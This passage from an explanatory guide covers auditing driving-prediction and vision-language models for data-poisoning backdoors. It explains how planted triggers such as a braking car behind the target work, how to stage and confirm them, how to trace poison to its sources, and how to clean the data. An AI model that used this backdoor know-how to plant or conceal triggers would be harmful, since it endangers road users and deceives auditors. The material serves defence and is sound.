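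However, the older automatic filters in the same study were unreliable, and several did worse than random selection. Against one attack, a random selection from the affected class was 83.3% clean, while the selection made by a filter based on early training losses was 69.0% clean. A filter that worked well against one attack often failed against another, which matters because an auditor does not know which attack to expect.

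An automatic filter may also delete genuine emergency stops and other rare manoeuvres from driving data. The program by Zeng and colleagues only has to keep a small clean subset to support other defences, but training a driving model requires the rare manoeuvres too.

A program can set aside suspicious clusters without deleting them, and a person can then review those clusters, starting with the ones whose loss would remove the most rare driving. Clusters of ordinary manoeuvres can stay out of training without anyone deciding whether they are poisoned, as long as there are plenty of clean examples elsewhere. This protects the emergency stops from being filtered out by mistake, but planted samples that the program misses will remain in the data, so the auditor still needs to review a random sample of what is left.

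## Confirming a suspicion and cleaning the data

A reviewer who flags a cluster has found a pattern in the data, but the auditor still has to find out whether the model learned it and whether anyone planted it. Staging the suspected trigger in ordinary scenes shows whether the model learned the pattern. Finding out whether someone planted it takes evidence from outside the model, such as camera footage that contradicts a recorded future.

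### Staging the suspected trigger

The test compares predictions for the same scene with and without the trigger:

1. Write down the trigger and the expected response before running anything, for example "a car 20 to 30 metres behind the target brakes to a stop within two seconds, and the target turns right". A written rule stops the auditor from adjusting the suspicion to fit the results.
2. Choose a few hundred scenes that the model has not trained on, preferably from a trusted source.
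3. Make two altered copies of each scene. In one, add a car that performs the trigger. In the other, add the same car in the same place but let it drive on steadily.
4. Run the suspect model on both copies and measure how far its prediction moves towards the expected response.
5. Repeat the test with a comparison model trained without the suspect data.

The steady car is a control, since any extra car may change a prediction a little. The added cars must not overlap with other cars or drive through walls. The auditor should vary the distance and braking slightly from scene to scene, because no driver can repeat a manoeuvre exactly. Messaoud and colleagues added random noise to their triggers for the same reason.

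The table below shows how an auditor would use the results. The suspect model's figures are the published ones for composite triggers at 5% poisoning. Messaoud and colleagues did not report how a clean model reacts to the same added car, so the comparison model's figures are invented.

| ADE against the unaltered path | Braking response | Curve response |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect model, no trigger | 3.5 m | 3.5 m |
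| Suspect model, trigger added | 6.7 m | 4.6 m |
| Comparison model, no trigger | 3.5 m | 3.5 m |
| Comparison model, trigger added | 3.8 m | 3.8 m |
| Rise in the suspect model beyond the comparison | 2.9 m | 0.8 m |

The curve looks like a weak result, but ADE understates it. Suppose a prediction is already 3.5 metres too far forward and the trigger moves it 3 metres to the right. The new error is √(3.5² + 3²), or 4.6 metres, so a shift of 3 metres adds only 1.1 metres to the error. It is better to measure the movement itself:

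$$s=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat p_t^{\,\text{trigger}}-\hat p_t^{\,\text{control}}\big)\cdot u$$

Here p̂ is the predicted position in each of the two copies, and u is an arrow one metre long in the expected direction (backwards for braking, to the right for a right-hand curve). If the model predicts several paths, the auditor should compute s for all of them, because the best path alone may not show the change.

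For a predictor like the one in the study, an average shift of about 3 metres beyond the comparison model would match the published braking attack and be strong confirmation. A weaker backdoor may move predictions less, so the auditor also needs a way to judge small shifts. The auditor can stage 99 other manoeuvres that nobody suspects, such as a car changing lanes far ahead. If the suspected trigger moves the predictions further than all 99, the probability of that happening by luck is 1%. Running a trained model takes little compute, so most of the work is preparing the scenes.

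The number of scenes matters too. If the shift varies from scene to scene with a standard deviation of 5 metres, 400 scenes give an average accurate to within about half a metre. With 25 scenes, the margin is 2 metres, which could hide a weak backdoor.

The auditor can also run the test in reverse by deleting the suspected trigger car from the flagged scenes. If the model then predicts that the target drives on, its earlier prediction depended on that car. This test needs no invented traffic. However, if the model has memorised the scenes it trained on, the prediction will not change even though the backdoor is real.

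A large shift shows that the model has learned the link, but not that anyone planted it, since a faulty annotation tool or local driving habits could cause the same shift.

### Retraining without the cluster

The auditor should then train a new model without the flagged cluster and stage the trigger again. If the shift disappears, the cluster was probably the cause. Trained models vary with their random starting values, so the auditor should train several with the cluster and several without it.

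Removing a cluster of braking cars also leaves the model with fewer examples of braking, which by itself could make it predict fewer stops. As a control, the auditor can instead remove the same number of genuine braking samples from the full dataset. If the shift falls just as much, the drop seen after removing the flagged cluster is little evidence that the cluster is poisoned.

If the shift persists after the cluster is removed and the model is retrained, the cluster may still be poisoned, because the poison left in the data may be enough to preserve the backdoor. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier experiments with BadNets in which removing a random half of the poisoned images and retraining did not eliminate the backdoor, whereas removing all of them did. In nuScenes, 5% poisoning is 1,609 training samples. If the flagged cluster holds 80% of them and nothing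 else, removing it leaves 322, about 1% of the remaining data. Nobody has tested whether 1% is enough to preserve a backdoor in a trajectory predictor.

Poison from several sources causes the same difficulty. *UTrace* (2024), a study of tracing poison to the organisations that contributed it, proves that the search can fail even with exact retraining. For example, if two suppliers each deliver enough poison to create the same backdoor, it remains when either supplier's data is left out, so both look innocent. An auditor with trusted data can instead add the suspect cluster to that data and check whether training on it produces a backdoor.

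Once staging has confirmed a trigger, a program can search the whole dataset using the written rule and list every scene in which the trigger precedes the response. This should catch planted samples that k-means grouped with ordinary paths. The auditor then removes or corrects the planted samples, retrains the model and stages the trigger again, repeating these steps until the shift is no larger than in the comparison model.

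### Tracing poison back from a failure

Sometimes a car on the road makes an inexplicable prediction before anyone has flagged any data. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that starts from one such failure and narrows the training set down to the samples responsible. It also uses clustering, but discards the benign cluster in each round.

The method describes each sample by the gradient of the last layer's parameters, which estimates how the model would change if it unlearned that sample. K-means divides the samples into two clusters. The program then makes a copy of the model forget one cluster by fine-tuning it to give every class equal probability on those samples, while keeping its normal answers on the rest. Finally, it checks the failure again. The cluster is innocent if

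$$\ell\big(F(x_a),y_a\big)\;\ge\;\ell\big(F^{-}(x_a),y_a\big)$$

where xₐ is the input that caused the failure, yₐ the wrong answer, F the original model, F⁻ the model after forgetting, and ℓ the loss. A low loss means that the model is confident in the wrong answer. If forgetting a cluster leaves it just as confident, or more so, that cluster did not cause the failure. The program sets it aside and divides the rest again, until no further cluster passes the check.

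In a test with BadNets on CIFAR-10, the original model's loss was 0.09. It fell to 0.02 after the model unlearned an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 after it unlearned a poisoned one, so the two were easy to tell apart. The search took 3.2 rounds on average. Across all the attacks on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the samples the search identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned samples. A run took about 11 minutes for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and three and a half hours for 2.6 million face images.

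The method was far better than adapted versions of older defences on the harder attacks. When the trigger was a pair of real eyeglasses, only 43.2% of the samples that spectral signatures flagged were poisoned, compared with 99.5% of those the new method flagged. The new method missed 2.9% of the poisoned samples in that test, but these seem to have contributed little to the attack. Removing them lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08%, while removing the same number of random poisoned samples lowered it by 1.02%.

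Shan and colleagues stress precision because the result may lead to an accusation. It can point to a supplier or a breached server when combined with records of where each sample came from.

Nobody appears to have tried this on trajectory prediction, and two parts would need replacing. Paths have no equivalent of giving every class equal probability, so the model would have to forget towards a neutral path, such as continuing at constant speed. The check would have to measure whether forgetting a cluster moves the prediction away from the wrong path. The investigator would also have to rule out ordinary mistakes, which trajectory predictors make far more often than good classifiers do.

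Later methods rely more on influence scores, which estimate how much each training sample contributed to one prediction. Li and colleagues found that these scores alone often miss the poisoned samples, so they track how the scores change when they alter the image on which the model failed. They give the image a random label and blur, rotate or recolour it. This breaks its connection to the poisoned samples, whose scores then drop consistently, while clean samples' scores show no clear trend. One failure is enough to start the search. For driving, the investigator might instead change the suspected trigger car's movement, but this is untested.

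Recent comparisons confirm that the choice of method matters. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and found that influence-based methods did poorly at retrieving the samples responsible. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) poisoned 5% of a language model's fine-tuning examples. Gradient-based methods did poorly in that test, but one that also used the model's internal representations found nearly all the poisoned examples. Because gradients worked well for Shan and colleagues but not in this test, an auditor should test any traceback method on a copy of the data with known planted samples before trusting it.

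Researchers have also extended traceback to other settings. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, look for malicious participants when many organisations train one model without pooling their data. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) covers models that complete code, and notes that earlier methods often need gradients that developers of such models don't keep. A driving company that wants to be able to use traceback should save gradients, or at least intermediate versions of the model, during training.

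### Off-road checks and masking

Clustering can miss planted paths that are scattered or resemble ordinary driving, so the auditor needs checks that don't rely on it. The simplest check uses the map to count recorded futures that leave the road. In nuScenes, planted curves raised the off-road share well above its usual 5%, but planted braking did not, probably because a car that stops early is less likely to reach a kerb or a faulty part of the map.

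The count of paths that leave the road is most useful for comparing suppliers. If the true share is 5%, the share measured in 1,000 independent samples would typically fall within about 1.4 percentage points of that, so a supplier with 9% would stand out. Samples from the same recording are not independent, so the share can vary more, and an old map can also raise it. The auditor should therefore look at where the paths leave the road before suspecting a supplier. This check cannot detect planted paths that stay on the road.

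Masking instead hides part of the input during training, so the model has fewer chances to connect trigger and response. Messaoud and colleagues tested three versions against a composite trigger. The last two columns give the increase in the model's average distance from the planted path when the trigger appeared, so a larger number means a weaker backdoor.

| What the model could not see in training | Rise in clean ADE | Backdoor at 10% poisoning | Backdoor at 30% |
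|---|---|---|---|
| All past positions except the last | 0.02 m | 2 m farther | 0.3 m farther |
| A random half of each past path | 0.5 m | 0.5 m farther | about 0.1 m difference |
| Each agent except the target, with 75% probability | about 0.1 m | 7.5 m in total | 0.8 m farther |

Hiding whole agents worked best. At 10% poisoning, it left the model 7.5 metres from the planted path, only a metre closer than a model trained without the backdoor. With a 75% chance of hiding each agent, the trigger car is visible in a quarter of the poisoned samples at any time. A poisoning rate of 10% therefore acts more like 2.5%, and the other 7.5% of samples contain the planted response without a visible trigger. At 30% poisoning, the trigger is still visible in 7.5% of all samples, which seems to be enough for the model to learn the backdoor.

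Masking half of each path was hardly worthwhile, since it worsened ordinary predictions as much as it weakened the backdoor. No version of masking removed the backdoor completely, and the effect was smallest where poisoning was heaviest. Masking may be a sensible precaution for data that an auditor cannot inspect properly, but it leaves the planted samples in the dataset, where the next model can learn from them.

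The small rise in clean ADE may also understate the harm from masking. Information about other agents helps the model predict, for example, that a car will brake for the vehicle ahead. Hiding three-quarters of those agents could teach the model to rely on them less, and average error would barely change if most cars in the test drive straight on. Before adopting masking, a developer should measure the error separately in scenes where agents affect each other.

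### Filtering agents that attract unusual attention

If the planted samples have escaped every check on the data, a filter in the car may still block the trigger. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models with Backdoors*, the 2025 journal version of the study, proposes one that uses attention weights. These are numbers that determine how much each agent contributes to the target's prediction. In their usual form, the weight of agent i is

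$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

where q is a list of d numbers that the network computes from the target's past movement, and k is a similar list for each other agent. The weights add up to 1. With ten agents of equal importance, each has a weight of 0.1. If a car 25 metres behind the target suddenly has a weight of 0.7, it is influencing the prediction far more than a car in that position should.

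The defence removes agents with abnormally high weights before the model makes its prediction. The researchers tested it on two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, with the predictors Autobot and Wayformer. According to the paper's abstract, it reduced the attacks' success at intersections, at roundabouts and on multi-lane roads without lowering accuracy on clean data.

The filter can be used without knowing the trigger or having the model's training data. Its weakness is that it can remove agents that deserve a high weight. A pedestrian who steps in front of the target should dominate the prediction, and removing that pedestrian could be more dangerous than the backdoor. Such moments are rare, so average accuracy can stay the same even if the filter makes this error. The filter might also miss a trigger made of two cars' movements, because the weight could be split between the cars,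 leaving each below the limit.

The weights may be more useful to an auditor for choosing which scenes to inspect. The auditor can run the suspect model on the training set and list the scenes in which an agent behind the target, or far from its route, has the highest weight. Unlike the filter, this list poses no risk to anyone on the road. No published experiment appears to have measured how many planted samples this method would find.

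### Testing a vision-language model without its data

A company that buys a vision-language model usually cannot cluster the model's training data. *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses only the model and 100 ordinary images. The test exploits a side effect of poisoning. If many training samples teach a model to answer "dog" when a trigger is present, the word becomes slightly more likely in all the model's answers, though the image's content normally overrides this tendency.

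The test adds heavy noise to each image, so that the model has to guess more, and boosts the words that become more likely as a result. It also generates a description in a way that suppresses guesswork, and keeps only the words that appear in the first description but not in the second. A clean model guesses different things for different images, whereas a backdoored one keeps returning to the attacker's word. In one example, a model described a skier in mid-jump as a dog. The score is

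$$S=p_{(1)}-p_{(2)}$$

where the two terms are the shares of the most common and second most common guessed words. A score above 0.023 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

The researchers tried six attacks on three models, with 24 poisoned and 24 clean versions for each combination. The test's accuracy ranged from 87.5% to 97.9%. The hardest trigger to detect was a change in the image's colours, where the test caught 19 to 21 of the 24 poisoned versions of each model. It wrongly flagged one or two of the 24 clean versions, so a single alarm is a reason to investigate further.

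Guo, Qin and colleagues did not test driving models. The attacks they tested replaced one object's name with another, such as "person" with "dog", so the test only has to detect a single word. In the graffiti attack on DriveVLM, the planted content could be a whole sentence in varied wording, and no single word would stand out. The test also requires access to the model's weights and a known backdoored model to set the threshold. The paper discusses attacks that leave the labels unchanged but gives no detection results for them.

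### Deleting, relabelling or recording again

Once the auditor has identified the planted samples, deleting them is the quickest repair. But deleting the whole cluster also removes any genuine samples in it. If a dataset has 300 genuine emergency stops and 100 of them are in a cluster with 500 planted stops, deleting that cluster removes a third of the genuine emergency stops.

The usual scores would hardly show the damage. If emergency stops make up 1% of the test data and the model's error on them doubles from 5 to 10 metres, the overall ADE rises by only 0.05 metres. The auditor should therefore report errors on rare manoeuvres separately, before and after cleaning. Li and colleagues found that retraining from scratch still worked well when clean images were deleted by mistake, while some faster methods of making a model forget lost much of their accuracy. But CIFAR-10 has thousands of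 similar images in each class, whereas a driving dataset may have only a few hundred emergency stops.

Relabelling keeps the scene and replaces the false future with the true one, which the auditor can take from an earlier version of the dataset or reconstruct from camera and lidar recordings. This is slower, but it has an advantage when some poisoned samples remain undetected. Schoepf (2024) points out in *Potion* that even full retraining fails then, because those samples teach the new model the trigger.

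Suppose an auditor has found 1,287 of the 1,609 planted samples. If the auditor deletes them, and the trigger appears nowhere else, all 322 remaining scenes with the trigger have the planted response. If the auditor relabels them instead, the trigger also appears in 1,287 scenes where the target drives on. Only 20% of the scenes with the trigger then have the planted response, so a model that minimises squared error should shift its prediction about 20% of the way towards the planted path. For braking, that is a shift of roughly 1.7 metres instead of 8.4. This calculation assumes that the model recognises the trigger perfectly, and nobody has tested it on driving data.

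To get this benefit, the auditor has to leave the trigger in the relabelled scenes, even if the attacker inserted the car that performs it. They should mark an inserted car as artificial so that nobody mistakes it for real traffic. They should also avoid using a model's prediction as the true future. The suspect model would reproduce the planted path, and even a trusted model would tend to replace a rare manoeuvre with an ordinary one.

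Recording new data can replace genuine examples that the auditor had to delete, although it cannot recover the original moments. For rare events, it takes far longer than any other option. If a fleet meets one emergency stop in every ten hours of driving, replacing 100 of them takes about 1,000 hours. Staging the stops on a test track is faster, but they may be so alike that a later audit flags them as a suspicious cluster.

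A reasonable order is to relabel the planted samples that have reliable recordings, delete the rest, and record again only if the error on a rare manoeuvre has clearly risen. Clean samples from the cluster should stay unless the reviewer cannot tell them from planted ones. The auditor also has to trace every other model trained on the same data, because cleaning the dataset does not repair models already in cars.

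### What the audit record should contain

The record should let another auditor repeat the work. It needs the exact dataset version with its hashes, the clustering settings and random seeds, and the identifier of every sample a reviewer opened, including those judged clean. It also needs the reviewers' hit rate on known samples, because the number of inspections means little without it.

For each suspected trigger, the record should contain the written rule with its date, the results of staging it in both models, and the results after retraining. It should list every deleted or relabelled sample with the reason and keep the original values, so that someone can reverse a mistake or examine the evidence in a dispute with a supplier. If the audit found nothing, the record should state the audit's limits, for example "a 99% chance of detecting a poisoning rate of 0.5%, if reviewers recognise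 70% of planted samples".

Anyone who knows a confirmed trigger can use it to attack any car that still runs the model. The auditor should keep the trigger in a separate file with restricted access until the manufacturer has replaced the model.

Existing rules cover parts of this. UN Regulation 155, which governs cybersecurity in the approval of new vehicle types, requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers and to be able to analyse attempted and successful attacks. It covers vehicle security in general and does not set out how to inspect training data. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, covers datasets more directly, including how developers should specify, check and maintain them throughout their use, but it deals mainly with safety failures rather than sabotage. The 2025 guidance from the US security agencies and their partners covers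 sabotage, and the records it recommends can help an investigator trace a planted sample to whoever supplied or altered it.
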